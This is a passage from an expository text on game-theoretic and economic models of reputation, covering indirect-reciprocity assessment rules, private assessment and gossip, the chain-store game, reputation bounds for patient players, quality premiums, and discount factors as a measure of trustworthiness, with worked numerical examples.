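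Economists already had a more general result. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies players who change partners over time. Each player carries a label, and when two players meet, a fixed rule updates their labels based only on their previous labels and their actions. Kandori proved that sufficiently patient players can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, even though nobody knows a partner's full history. For instance, a label might mark a player as an offender who must accept bad treatment for a fixed number of rounds before others forgive them.

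Kandori also gave an example of cooperation without labels. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so cheating spreads through the community and eventually hurts the player who began it. This threat can keep patient players honest, but one mistake is enough to make cooperation collapse. With labels, players can direct the punishment at the offender and then end it.

### Choosing a rule and its error rates

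None of these labels estimates a probability. Suppose seller A has made 9 good deliveries out of 10, and seller B has made 48 out of 60. If a good delivery counts as help and a bad one as a refusal, A's image score is 8 and B's is 36. B scores much higher because it has sold more, although its success rate is lower. In the version with two labels, each seller's label depends only on its most recent delivery. A buyer who wants to know the chance that the next parcel will arrive can use the beta estimate instead.

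Labels are meant to deter bad conduct, so they address moral hazard more than adverse selection. "Estimation" here means choosing an assessment rule and working out how many errors can occur under it before players do better by refusing to help.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculated this for labels that everyone shares. Let m be the probability that a donor gets the wrong label, e the probability that a player who intends to help fails to do so, and d the probability that a refusal looks like help. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are both stable if

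b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

The factor of 2 appears because wrong labels reduce the incentive to help in two ways: some helpers get bad labels, and some refusers get good ones. If all three error rates are 10%, the benefit has to be at least 1.54 times the cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, each error rate could rise to about 22% before cooperation became unstable.

The formula also shows that Stern Judging does not tolerate more errors than Simple Standing, even though it was often the most successful of the eight in earlier simulations. Its advantage seems to be that players who deviate from it lose more on average, which makes it harder for them to spread.

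All of this work assumes that somebody supplies the rule. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) examines whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation through learning alone, without a designer telling them that gossip is valuable.

### When players disagree about labels

Under "public assessment", everyone sees the same label for a player, even when it is wrong. If an observer mistakes X's help for a refusal and tells the whole group, everyone believes X is bad and regards the next refusal to help X as justified. The mistake is unfair to X but causes no disagreement within the group. Under "private assessment", players form their own opinions from what they happen to see.

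Nowak and Sigmund had already found that cooperation is harder to sustain with private scores. In one set of simulations, about ten onlookers saw each interaction, whatever the group size, and only they and the recipient updated the donor's score. On average, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight in this setting. They first simulated groups of 90 players, in which 30 followed one of the eight rules, 30 always helped and 30 always refused. Each onlooker saw an interaction with probability 0.9 and misread what it saw with probability 0.05. Over the second million interactions, the researchers recorded how often the rule's followers considered other players good.

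They then let the strategies compete in a population of 50, with a benefit five times the cost and the same rates of observation and error. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switched to a random strategy. The second and third columns of the table show how the rules differ in two situations, and the last column gives the average share of the population that followed each rule.

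| Rule | A good player helps a bad one | A bad player refuses a bad one | Followers considered good | Defectors considered good | Share following the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Good | Bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | 90% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L4 | Good | Good | 87% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | 65% | 42% | Under 1% |
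| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% | Under 1% |
| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern Judging does worst at telling players apart. Its followers end up assigning labels no more accurately than a coin flip would, so they treat one another the same way they treat defectors. If labels had been public and wrong 5% of the time, with no other errors, Stern Judging would have been stable whenever the benefit exceeded 1.11 times the cost. Followers of Judging come to regard everyone as bad and help nobody, so Judging's 50% share reflects no cooperation.

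The second column largely explains how well followers think of one another. Suppose Y has misread one of X's actions and is the only player who believes X is bad. W then helps X. Under Stern Judging, Y gives W a bad label for helping a player Y considers bad, while everyone else gives W a good one, so Y and the others now disagree about W as well as X. Under Simple Standing, help always earns a good label, so they agree about W.

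How a rule labels a good player who helps a bad one also matters in two other models. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* uses reputations that vary by degrees and identifies this label as the key factor in how quickly a group recovers from a single disagreement. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the most successful rules under private assessment all label such a player good, while only half of the leading eight do.

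The third column shows why four rules lose to defectors even though some of their followers think well of one another. Under L3 to L6, a bad player gets a good label by refusing to help another bad player. Defectors refuse everybody, so the more of them there are, the more often they meet one another and get good labels. Hilbe and colleagues found that once defectors had taken over, these rules rarely displaced them.

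Consistent Standing was the only rule to do well against both unconditional helpers and defectors, but its followers often mistook one another for bad players. Cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even when the rule was common. When the benefit of help was between about 1.5 and 5 times its cost, players could also invade by changing one entry in the rule, so that a good player who refuses to help a bad one is labelled bad.

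These simulations leave little doubt that the stability of the leading eight depends on shared labels. The exact proportions of each strategy are less informative, because in most runs each rule faced only two competitors and populations contained a single strategy most of the time. When Hilbe and colleagues made random strategy switches more frequent, L1, L2 and L7 could coexist with unconditional helpers for long periods, although defectors could still break up the L1 and L7 mixtures.

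### Forgiveness, finer scores and gossip

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines two forms of forgiveness that could offset mistaken bad labels. Players sometimes assign a good label where the rule calls for a bad one, or they sometimes help a recipient they consider bad. Both forms increased cooperation when everyone followed the same rule, but they mostly failed when the rules had to compete with defectors.

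The reason is that players cannot forgive only the innocent. When they forgive by assigning good labels, some of those labels go to defectors, and because each player forgives at random, they create new disagreements much as errors do. Helping recipients with bad labels avoids these disagreements but also helps defectors. Staying was the only rule that gained from forgiveness. It produced the most cooperation when its followers helped about 8% of the players they would otherwise have refused, but even with this kind of forgiveness its share remained below 30%.

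Finer scores worked much better. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) combined the leading eight with something like image scoring. Each observer keeps a score from −5 to 5 for every other player, adding 1 for an action that is good under the rule and subtracting 1 for a bad one. To decide how to treat a player, the observer compares the score with a threshold of 0. If X's score is 4 and Y mistakes one of X's good actions for a bad one, the score drops to 3 and Y still considers X good.

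With the same group size, payoffs and error rates as in the 2018 competition, the average shares of L1 and L7 rose from 30% and 24% to more than 80%. L2, already at 89% in 2018, stayed above 80%. Cooperation stayed at around 85% even when observers misread 10% of what they saw. An intermediate number of levels gave the most cooperation. L3 to L6 still lost to defectors, which makes sense because finer scores correct occasional mistakes, while these four rules systematically reward defectors for refusing one another.

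A third approach is to let players talk until they agree. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail under private assessment might sustain full cooperation if players shared and discussed what they saw. A public record would only partly produce such agreement. For example, all clients can see the same feedback about an agent in the ERC-8004 registry, but those that apply different rules to it may still disagree about whether the agent is good.

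*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses gossip in the donation game and also tests it with language-model agents. In its version of the game, players alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. Only the two players involved see what the donor does, but the recipient then sends a message about it to the whole group. Donors help unless a message has reported that their recipient once refused to help someone.

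A donor that helps gives up c now and receives b in the next round. The discount factor is the value of a gain one round later as a fraction of its value now. If recipients report truthfully and the game has no fixed end, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. Zhu and colleagues derive the same condition for a game in which everyone sees every action, so truthful gossip can fully replace direct observation.

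If the game has a known last round, cooperation breaks down. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so earning a good label in the round before it brings no benefit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Even without a last round, everyone refusing to help is still an equilibrium, alongside cooperation. If nobody expects others to act on gossip, a donor gains nothing from a good report.

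## Reputation as a belief about an agent's hidden type

The players in the gossip game are all alike, so a refusal reveals nothing about what kind of player the donor is. It hurts the donor only because the others respond to it. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, call this the "interpretive" approach, because "reputation" is only a name for one way of playing the game. The weakness they point out is that the players face the same game after every round, so however many good deliveries a seller has made, buyers have no more reason under this theory to expect another than they had at the start.

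This approach assumes that agents differ in lasting ways that others cannot see. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics, which they use to predict what it will do. In the simplest models, a seller is one of two types. A committed seller is always honest, even when it could gain by cheating, while an opportunist does whatever pays best. The seller's reputation for honesty is the probability buyers assign to it being the committed type.

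Some researchers on software agents use "reputation" in a similar way. In *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, Hazard and Singh connect reputation with what an agent is, judged from its past, and trust with what it will choose to do. This distinction is hard to maintain in the economic models, where beliefs about an agent's type affect its choices.

### Updating the belief

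Suppose buyers start out 10% sure that a seller is committed, and think an opportunist would act honestly half the time. If μ is their belief before an honest act and h is the probability that an opportunist acts honestly, Bayes' theorem gives their belief afterwards as

μ′ = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)h).

One honest act raises the belief that the seller is committed to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. Longer sequences are easier to work out with odds. A committed seller is twice as likely as an opportunist to act honestly, so each honest act doubles the odds that the seller is committed. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9 after five honest acts, a probability of about 78%.

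After one act of cheating, the belief that the seller is committed falls to zero, because a committed seller never cheats, and later honesty cannot restore it. A single dishonest act has a much smaller effect on the beta estimate. After five honest acts and one dishonest one, the beta estimate is 6/8, or 0.75, whereas buyers who assume these two types expect honesty only half the time.

So far the opportunist has acted honestly at random, with a fixed probability. If it knows how buyers form their beliefs, it has a reason to imitate the committed type, which makes honest acts less informative. If opportunists act honestly 90% of the time, one honest act raises the belief only from 10% to 11%, and five raise it to 16%. If they always act honestly, the belief stays at 10%.

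Buyers who learn less in this way may still get better service. When h = 0.9, the chance that the next act is honest is 91% from the start, compared with 55% when h = 0.5. An agent can therefore have a low reputation in this sense and still behave very well.

### The chain-store game

The best-known model of such imitation concerns a reputation for toughness rather than honesty. In a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten, a chain store has branches in several towns, and a competitor in each town decides, one town after another, whether to enter the market. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the store should fight the early competitors to scare off the later ones.

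Selten showed that fighting early entrants cannot deter later ones if everyone knows the store's payoffs, for the same reason that cooperation breaks down in a gossip game with a known last round. In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it will share the market whatever it did before. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't deter the last entrant, so the store will share that market too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town.

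Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added the assumption that competitors assign a small probability to the store being "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. A "weak" store loses 1 by fighting, gets 0 by sharing, and gains more than 1 if the competitor stays out. In their worked example, the initial probability of a strong store is 10%, and a competitor gains ½ if the store shares the market and loses ½ if it fights. A competitor therefore enters only if the chance of a fight is no more than one half.

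| Competitors left, including this one | Belief that the store is strong | Chance that a weak store would fight | Overall chance of a fight | What the competitor does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 100% | Stays out |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 80% | Stays out |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 40% | Enters |
| 2, after one fight | 25% | 33% | 50% | Either |
| 1, after two fights | 50% | 0% | 50% | Either |

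With many towns left, a weak store would certainly fight, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is weak, and by Selten's argument every later competitor would then enter. The competitors know this and stay out. The store's reputation protects it even though they believe throughout that there is only a 10% chance it is strong.

A much smaller doubt would deter competitors almost as well. In this example, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. A strong store is at least twice as likely to fight as the competitor expects, so if the store does fight, the belief that it is strong at least doubles. Three doublings raise that belief from 10% to above 50%, and nine raise it from 0.1% to above 50%. The number of competitors who might test the store therefore depends on the size of the doubt, not on the number of towns. With a doubt of 0.1%,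 competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusion with a different source of doubt. Their competitors know that a store choosing freely would lose money by fighting, but suspect that it might follow a fixed rule of fighting everyone. Suppose a competitor gains 1 by sharing a market, nothing if the store fights, and at least 0.75 by investing elsewhere. If competitors initially think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the store follows the rule, at most 4 will enter against a store that always fights. The limit is 9 for a chance of one in a million and 14 for one in a billion.

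These results hold only if competitors see every earlier move. Kreps and Wilson also assume that competitors never take a fight as evidence of weakness, because without this assumption the game has other, less sensible equilibria. They concede that a reputation is easy to destroy in their model, and that this is partly why reputation is so powerful there. A store that could share one market without losing much of its reputation would have less reason to fight.

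The store also has an advantage over competitors who appear only once. If it instead faces one competitor that keeps returning and might itself be strong, both have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that the two may then fight for some time, each hoping the other will give in.

### What a patient seller can secure

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved a more general result for one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate it with a seller that can do careful or careless work, and buyers who can order a customized or a standard product. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

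| | Customized product | Standard product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, careless work always pays the seller 1 more, so the buyer orders the standard product and each gets 1. If the seller could publicly bind itself to careful work, the buyer would order the customized product and the seller would get 2. This is the seller's Stackelberg payoff, the most it can get by committing itself to one action before the buyer chooses. In symbols,

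v* = maxₐ min₍b ∈ B(a)₎ u(a, b),

where a is the seller's action, B(a) is the set of the buyer's best responses to it, and u is the seller's payoff.

When the seller cannot bind itself but is patient, the repeated game has equilibria that pay it anything from 1 to 2. In the worst of them, buyers expect careless work and get it. Fudenberg and Levine showed that a small doubt about the seller's type rules out the bad ones. Suppose buyers give some positive probability μ to a type that always takes the action behind v*. Then for any margin η > 0, however small, there is a discount factor δ̄ < 1 such that whenever the seller's discount factor δ is above δ̄,

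U ≥ v* − η

in every Nash equilibrium. Here U is an opportunist's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone.

The proof limits how often buyers can be surprised, much like the argument for the chain store. Suppose the seller always does careful work. A buyer orders the standard product only if it thinks careful work is no more likely than careless work. Each time the seller does careful work for such a buyer, the probability buyers assign to the seller being committed at least doubles. If μ is 10%, this can happen at most three times. The seller gets 0 in those rounds and 2 in all the others, so its average payoff is at least 2δ³, even if all three come at the start. An opportunist can always choose this strategy, so no equilibrium can give it less.

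With δ = 0.99, the guarantee is 1.94. With δ = 0.9, it falls to 1.46. If μ is only one in a thousand, there can be nine surprises, and the guarantee is 1.83 with δ = 0.99 and 0.77 with δ = 0.9. A guarantee of 0.77 is useless, because the seller can get 1 by doing careless work. For the guarantee to be useful, the seller has to be more patient when μ is smaller.

The bound applies to the seller's earnings and does not guarantee honesty. Buyers in this example order the customized product whenever careful work is more likely than not, so a seller known to be careful two times out of three would earn 2⅓. If buyers also suspect that the seller may be of this type, a patient opportunist can earn more by imitating it than by imitating one that is always careful.

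Fudenberg and Levine assume that each opponent plays only once, sees all earlier play, and chooses at the same time as the long-lived player. The result is much weaker if the buyers are long-lived too. It can also fail when the buyer first decides whether to buy, as Mailath and Samuelson show with one such game. If nobody buys, the seller cannot show how it would have behaved, so buyers may refuse forever, leaving even a seller willing to be honest with no earnings. This seems a serious limitation for markets of software agents, where a client can usually pick another provider.

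The game also has to last long enough for the seller to convince buyers. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that a player's action can end permanently. Play may then stop before the long-lived player has gone through all the surprises the bound allows, and if it does, the early losses are no longer negligible.

Better information about types can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose that in each round buyers receive an independent report on whether the seller is committed, such as an inspection the seller cannot influence. Mailath and Samuelson show that if the reports are correct 60% of the time, a very patient seller is still sure of about 1.77. If they are correct more than about 78% of the time, the method guarantees nothing useful, because buyers learn that the seller is an opportunist too quickly for imitating the committed type to be reliably worthwhile.

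### Noise and the loss of reputation

In the examples so far, buyers see exactly what the seller did. Usually they see only a result that depends partly on luck, as when a carefully packed parcel arrives broken. The payoff bound still holds for a sufficiently patient seller, provided the results eventually let buyers tell the seller's actions apart. But an opportunist's reputation does not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that the buyers' belief that such a seller is committed almost surely falls to zero in the long run.

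Their theorem has three main conditions.

- Every result is possible whatever the seller does, so no single result proves that it cheated.
- With enough results, buyers can work out from their frequencies how the seller has been acting.
- Buyers have one best response to the committed type, and an opportunist facing that response in a single round would do better by acting differently from the committed type.

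The proof assumes that the belief settles above zero and derives a contradiction. If buyers have stopped learning, they must be unable to tell the two types apart, so they must expect even an opportunist to behave like the committed type. They therefore keep trusting the seller whatever the latest result is. An opportunistic seller eventually realizes that a single bad result no longer has consequences and cheats, which contradicts the buyers' expectation that both types behave alike.

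For example, suppose parcels arrive safely 90% of the time after careful work and 60% after careless work, and the opportunist is careless only once in 20 deliveries. If buyers are 50% sure that the seller is committed, one broken parcel lowers their belief to about 47%, a small loss compared with the occasional saving. But over 5,000 deliveries, the odds that the seller is committed typically fall from even to about 1 in 400. Hazard and Singh describe a similar case, in which a manufacturer's new managers slowly cut back on quality controls for as long as the company stays ahead of its competitors.

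The theorem is consistent with the payoff bound. The bound applies to the payoff calculated at the start, when a patient seller can expect many good years. The theorem holds patience fixed and describes the distant future, which has little effect on that payoff. In Mailath and Samuelson's version of the product game, careful work produces a good result two thirds of the time and careless work one third of the time. Without any doubt about types, the seller is careless in every round and earns 1. With a small doubt and enough patience, it expects at least 1¾, but in some equilibria it almost certainly ends up careless for ever.

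Buyers who arrive late in a seller's life therefore benefit less from the seller's reputation than early ones. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation requires something that keeps renewing buyers' doubt about the seller's type, such as a type that can change. ERC-8004's transferable handles might have this effect, since buyers can never be sure that the old owner still controls a handle. This would help only if some new owners were committed, or if buyers at least thought so.

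### Who forms the reputation

Conte and Paolucci object that game theorists ignore the agents that confer a reputation, and their objection applies to these models. According to Squazzoni, they argue that game theorists reduce a web of relationships to pairs of players and study the effects of reputation instead of the process that produces it. The chain-store game fits this description because all the competitors see every fight, apply the same theorem and reach the same belief. They don't need to ask each other what happened in earlier towns, so false reports can't affect the store's reputation.

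The best reply is that the theory does include the agents that form the reputation, since the reputation consists of their beliefs. It can also represent the case that interests Conte and Paolucci most, an agent acting on a reputation it does not believe. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, two competitors decide in turn whether to enter a store's markets. Both know that the store would lose from the fight itself, but the store thinks there is a 50% chance that the second competitor is unsure of this. The store loses 0.2 by fighting the first competitor. If the second is unsure, the fight also keeps it out of a market worth 1 to the store. The expected gain is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the store would fight, and the first competitor stays out even though it knows that the fight itself would be a loss for the store.

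The theory also allows some hearsay. Mailath and Samuelson note that the payoff bound still holds if buyers receive private signals instead of a public record, as long as the signals depend only on what the seller does, so a noisy but disinterested report would qualify.

This answers the objection that the theory leaves out other agents' minds, but only partly answers the objection about transmission. A witness's report may depend on the witness's own interests as well as on the seller's conduct. A theorist could model each witness as another player with a hidden type, but the models described here do not, and they do not explain why anyone would pass on a rumour.

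### What a buyer has to know

To estimate a reputation in this sense, a buyer needs a list of possible types, a prior probability for each, and a strategy for the opportunist. The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. Seller A made 9 good deliveries out of 10, and seller B made 48 out of 60. If committed sellers never failed, one bad delivery would be enough to identify either seller as an opportunist. Suppose instead that a committed seller delivers well 90% of the time and that the prior is 10%.

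| Assumed success rate of an opportunist | Belief that A is committed | Belief that B is committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 14% | Under 1% |

From the same records, the buyer would conclude that B is almost certainly committed under one assumption and almost certainly an opportunist under the other. In the first row, B looks committed only because its success rate of 80% is closer to 90% than to 50%. The buyer would expect B's next delivery to succeed with probability 0.90, although its 60 deliveries suggest a probability near 0.80, because the list of types has none with a success rate near 80%. The beta estimate avoids this mistake by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as a possible type, but it does not account for sellers that change their behavior because they are being judged.

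The prior matters most for short records. In the second row, raising the prior from 10% to 50% raises the buyer's belief about A from 14% to 59%, but its belief about B only reaches 7%. A marketplace might estimate the prior from the share of past sellers that turned out to be reliable.

The opportunist's strategy is the hardest of the three to work out because it changes with the situation. In the chain-store example, a weak store's probability of fighting falls from 100% to 0% over the last five towns. To calculate the opportunist's strategy, a buyer has to know how much the opportunist gains by cheating, how patient it is and how many more deals it expects.

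Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any prediction by choosing a suitable small doubt about an agent's type, and they add that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. Fudenberg and Levine's bound is less exposed to this criticism because it depends only on the probability of one committed type, whatever other types buyers consider possible. But the bound describes what a seller can earn from a good reputation and does not predict whether a buyer's next parcel will arrive.

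## Reputation as expected future gain

One meaning of reputation that Koźlak and colleagues list is an evaluation of the future advantages of cooperating with someone. Taken literally, these are the partner's advantages, so a buyer would estimate its expected gain from dealing with seller A. Economists more often ask what seller A can expect to gain from keeping its good name. The two gains belong to different agents and can diverge. For example, a seller that plans to close next week may have the best record in the market but almost nothing to gain by staying honest.

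### What the buyer can expect to gain

Suppose a good delivery leaves the buyer 4 better off after paying for it, and a bad one leaves it 10 worse off. If p is the probability of a good delivery, the buyer's expected gain is

4p − 10(1 − p).

The beta estimates are 0.83 for seller A and 0.79 for seller B, so the buyer's expected gain is about 1.7 from A and 1.1 from B. The buyer should choose A, but buying from B would still be better than buying nothing. In general, if the buyer can gain g or lose l, a deal is worth making when the probability p of a gain exceeds l/(g + l), which is 0.71 here.

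| Terms | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sellers: gain 4 or lose 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Both sellers: gain 4 or lose 18 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| B charges 1 less, so the buyer gains 5 or loses 9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| B refunds part of the price, so the buyer gains 4 or loses 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

If both sellers offer the same terms, the one more likely to deliver the parcel safely ranks first, whatever the stakes. Higher stakes widen the gap in expected gain and can make B not worth hiring at all. B ranks above A if it charges over 0.6 less, because the buyer pays the price whether or not the parcel arrives safely, so a discount adds its full amount to the expected gain.

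The computer scientist Stephen Marsh built a similar calculation into software agents in the early 1990s. As Giardini and colleagues describe it, an agent that receives an offer weighs the other agent's reputation against factors such as the possible payoff and the importance of the deal. It accepts if the result is above a "cooperation threshold", and afterwards updates the reputation based on how the deal went. A buyer that cares only about its expected gain would set the threshold at the break-even probability. When a failure costs 10, that probability is 0.71, and both sellers are above it. When a failure costs 18, it rises to 0.82, and only A is above it. In Marsh's approach, other agents may also lower an agent's reputation for refusing an offer, which the expected gain doesn't take into account.

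This calculation is weak because it estimates p from past deals, and the next deal may be different. Hazard and Singh object that several well-known systems, including EigenTrust and TRAVOS, cannot predict whether an agent that reliably delivered one item would also deliver a million. A bigger order increases the buyer's potential loss. It also increases what the seller could gain by cheating, so p may fall. To predict how far, the buyer has to consider the seller's incentives.

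### When honesty pays

Suppose a seller can make an extra 10 by cheating once, after which nobody deals with it again. If it stays honest, its good name brings in 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ per round, the good name is worth

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ).

Honesty pays if this is at least 10. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2δ ≥ 10 − 10δ, so

δ ≥ 10/12 = 5/6.

Suppose cheating brings a seller 10 once, while a good name brings in 2 in each later round. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 values its good name at 18 and stays honest, while one with a discount factor of 0.8 values it at 8 and cheats. In general, if cheating brings in G once and a good name brings in v per round, the discount factor has to be at least G/(G + v) for the seller to stay honest. Here that is 10/12, which matches A's beta estimate only by coincidence.

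The discount factor can also reflect a seller's circumstances. If a firm borrows at an interest rate r per round, its discount factor is 1/(1 + r), so a discount factor of 5/6 corresponds to a rate of 20%. A firm that expects to close soon has a low discount factor even if its owners are patient.

The condition also assumes that buyers always discover cheating. If they discover only half of it, the expected loss from cheating once is halved, and the seller needs a discount factor of at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

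### Why buyers pay extra for a good name

Klein and Leffler (1981) point out in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that ordinary competition would remove the 2 per round. They consider firms that place no value on honesty for its own sake and whose promises no court will enforce. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period. Even so, if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, a firm earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers who want good quality therefore have to pay more than the cost of producing it. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

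Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how large the premium has to be. Let c(q) be the cost of producing quality q, and c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality a seller can get away with. If r is the interest rate per round, the price is

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

If good work costs 20, the worst work costs 10 and the interest rate is 20%, the price is 22. An honest seller earns 2 per round and a cheat earns 12 once, the same numbers as in the example above.

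Shapiro also explains why new sellers don't enter and compete the premium away. Buyers have no reason to believe a newcomer, so it first has to sell good work that costs 20 for 10, the price of the worst work. It loses 10 in that round and then earns 2 in every later round. At an interest rate of 20%, those later earnings are worth 10 in the first round, so the newcomer breaks even. The premium therefore both deters sellers from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation, as Shapiro (1983) describes in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the published version of this work.

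In this theory, a reputation is a capital asset whose value can change even if the seller's behaviour doesn't. If a new law bans the worst work, so that the cheapest legal work costs 15, a seller who cheats saves only 5. The premium falls to 1, and an established seller's reputation loses half its value.

The premium also depends on how quickly buyers react. In Shapiro's model, it doubles if buyers have an even chance of missing the true quality in each round. The premium shrinks when sales are frequent, because the interest rate per round is lower. At 20% annual interest, an agent that trades daily has a rate of about 0.05% per round, so a premium of about 0.005 would be enough to deter it from cutting quality to save 10.

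Software agents can trade much faster than that, which seems encouraging, but Shapiro's basic model has each seller make one item per round. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms can expand, so a cheat sells as much as it can at the high price before customers find out. They show that some premium will still keep firms honest unless cheating involves a very large expansion. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to exceed 20 times what the firm would otherwise produce. Few factories could expand that much, but a software agent might be able to accept thousands of orders before the first complaint.

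Klein and Leffler also explain why economists connect reputation with advertising. Established firms compete for the premium by buying things that, like collateral, they stand to lose. A logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop loses its value if customers leave. Heavy advertising shows buyers that a firm earns a premium large enough to pay for it, and so has something to lose, even if the advertisement contains no information about the product.

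Other researchers have tried to measure a firm's reputation by asking people about it. Giardini and colleagues describe an index that Cravens and colleagues (2003) based on interviews with 650 chief executives. They doubt that anyone could easily use the index because it has so many entries, from global strategy to the attributes of employees. A price premium captures fewer aspects of reputation, but it is measured in money and can be used directly in the honesty condition.

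### Patience as a measure of trustworthiness

If two sellers face the same temptation to cheat and place the same value on a good name, the honesty condition depends only on how patient each one is. Hazard and Singh conclude in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce* that an agent's trustworthiness is its discount factor. Their intuition is that a shop for local residents will sell better goods than a tourist trap because it expects its customers to come back.

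They make four assumptions.

- An agent's trustworthiness changes slowly enough for recent measurements to remain useful.
- An observer can compare one agent's gains and losses with another's.
- The total value of several events to an agent is the sum of their separate values.
- Agents are rational, so they make and keep commitments only when this maximizes their own utility.

Their definition also requires trustworthiness to be a single number, such that an agent with a higher number will, all else equal, give up more to keep a commitment. The agent's preferences must also be stable over time. If it is indifferent between two sets of commitments today, it should still be indifferent when both sets are postponed by a month.

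From these conditions, Hazard and Singh derive the discount factor in roughly three steps.

1. Because values add up, an agent's total utility is a sum with one term for each event, and each term depends on the size of the event and when it happens.
2. Moving every event s rounds later must not change the agent's preferences. This works if the delay multiplies every term by the same amount. A factor of the form xᵗ for an event t rounds away does this, since xᵗ⁺ˢ = xˢxᵗ.
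3. Keeping a commitment costs something now and brings a reward later. A larger x gives the later reward more weight, so the agent will bear a larger cost. Trustworthiness is the only number on which agents may differ, so x must be trustworthiness. A number that weights future gains in this way is by definition a discount factor.

Suppose keeping a promise lowers an agent's payoff by 10 now and raises it by 12 in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later gain at 10.8 and keeps the promise, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values it at 9.6 and breaks the promise.

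The proof shows that when everything else is equal, only patience can distinguish agents. This result depends largely on the definition, which requires trustworthiness to be a single number and assigns all other differences to the agents' costs and payoffs. A seller that hates breaking promises therefore has a higher cost of cheating, not a higher trustworthiness. The definition also separates trustworthiness from skill. Hazard and Singh give the example of an agent that repairs cars well and cooks badly but is equally trustworthy at both, although in ordinary speech few people would say they trusted its cooking.

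A separate measure of a seller's patience is still useful because a buyer can use it in different markets. The seller's success rate on small orders may not hold for large ones, but the buyer can put the seller's discount factor into the honesty condition along with the stakes of the next deal.

### Inferring patience from quality

A buyer cannot see a seller's discount factor, but each choice the seller makes limits what it can be. In an example from Hazard and Singh, a seller offers an item for $5. A good one costs it $4 and a poor one $1, so supplying a poor one would bring in an extra $3. The buyer will tell three other customers about a poor item, each of whom normally buys one good item per round. The seller would then lose $3 of profit in every later round. The two choices are equally good when

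3 = 3δ / (1 − δ),

which gives δ = 1/2. If the item turns out to be good, the buyer learns that the seller's discount factor is at least 1/2. If it is poor, the discount factor is at most 1/2. A buyer that started out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now estimate it at 3/4 or 1/4.

Reports from several buyers can narrow the range. If one buyer reports a discount factor of at least 1/2, another reports at most 7/8, and both are right, the estimate is the midpoint, 11/16.

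Suppose this seller next faces the deal in which cheating brings in 10 and a good name is worth 2 per round. It will be honest only if its discount factor is at least 5/6. Values from 5/6 to 7/8 make up a ninth of the remaining range, so the buyer should expect honesty with a probability of about 11%. A buyer that judged the seller only by its good conduct in the small deal would be much too optimistic.

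### Inferring patience from prices and haggling

Some of the evidence comes from choices unrelated to keeping promises. Hazard and Singh imagine someone selling a used snowblower in Los Angeles, where it is hard to guess what anyone would pay. The seller starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody buys. An impatient seller lowers the price faster.

Suppose the buyer's highest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything up to some maximum, and the buyer accepts as soon as the price is low enough. The seller's best strategy is then to multiply its price in each round by

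1 / (1 + √(1 − δ)).

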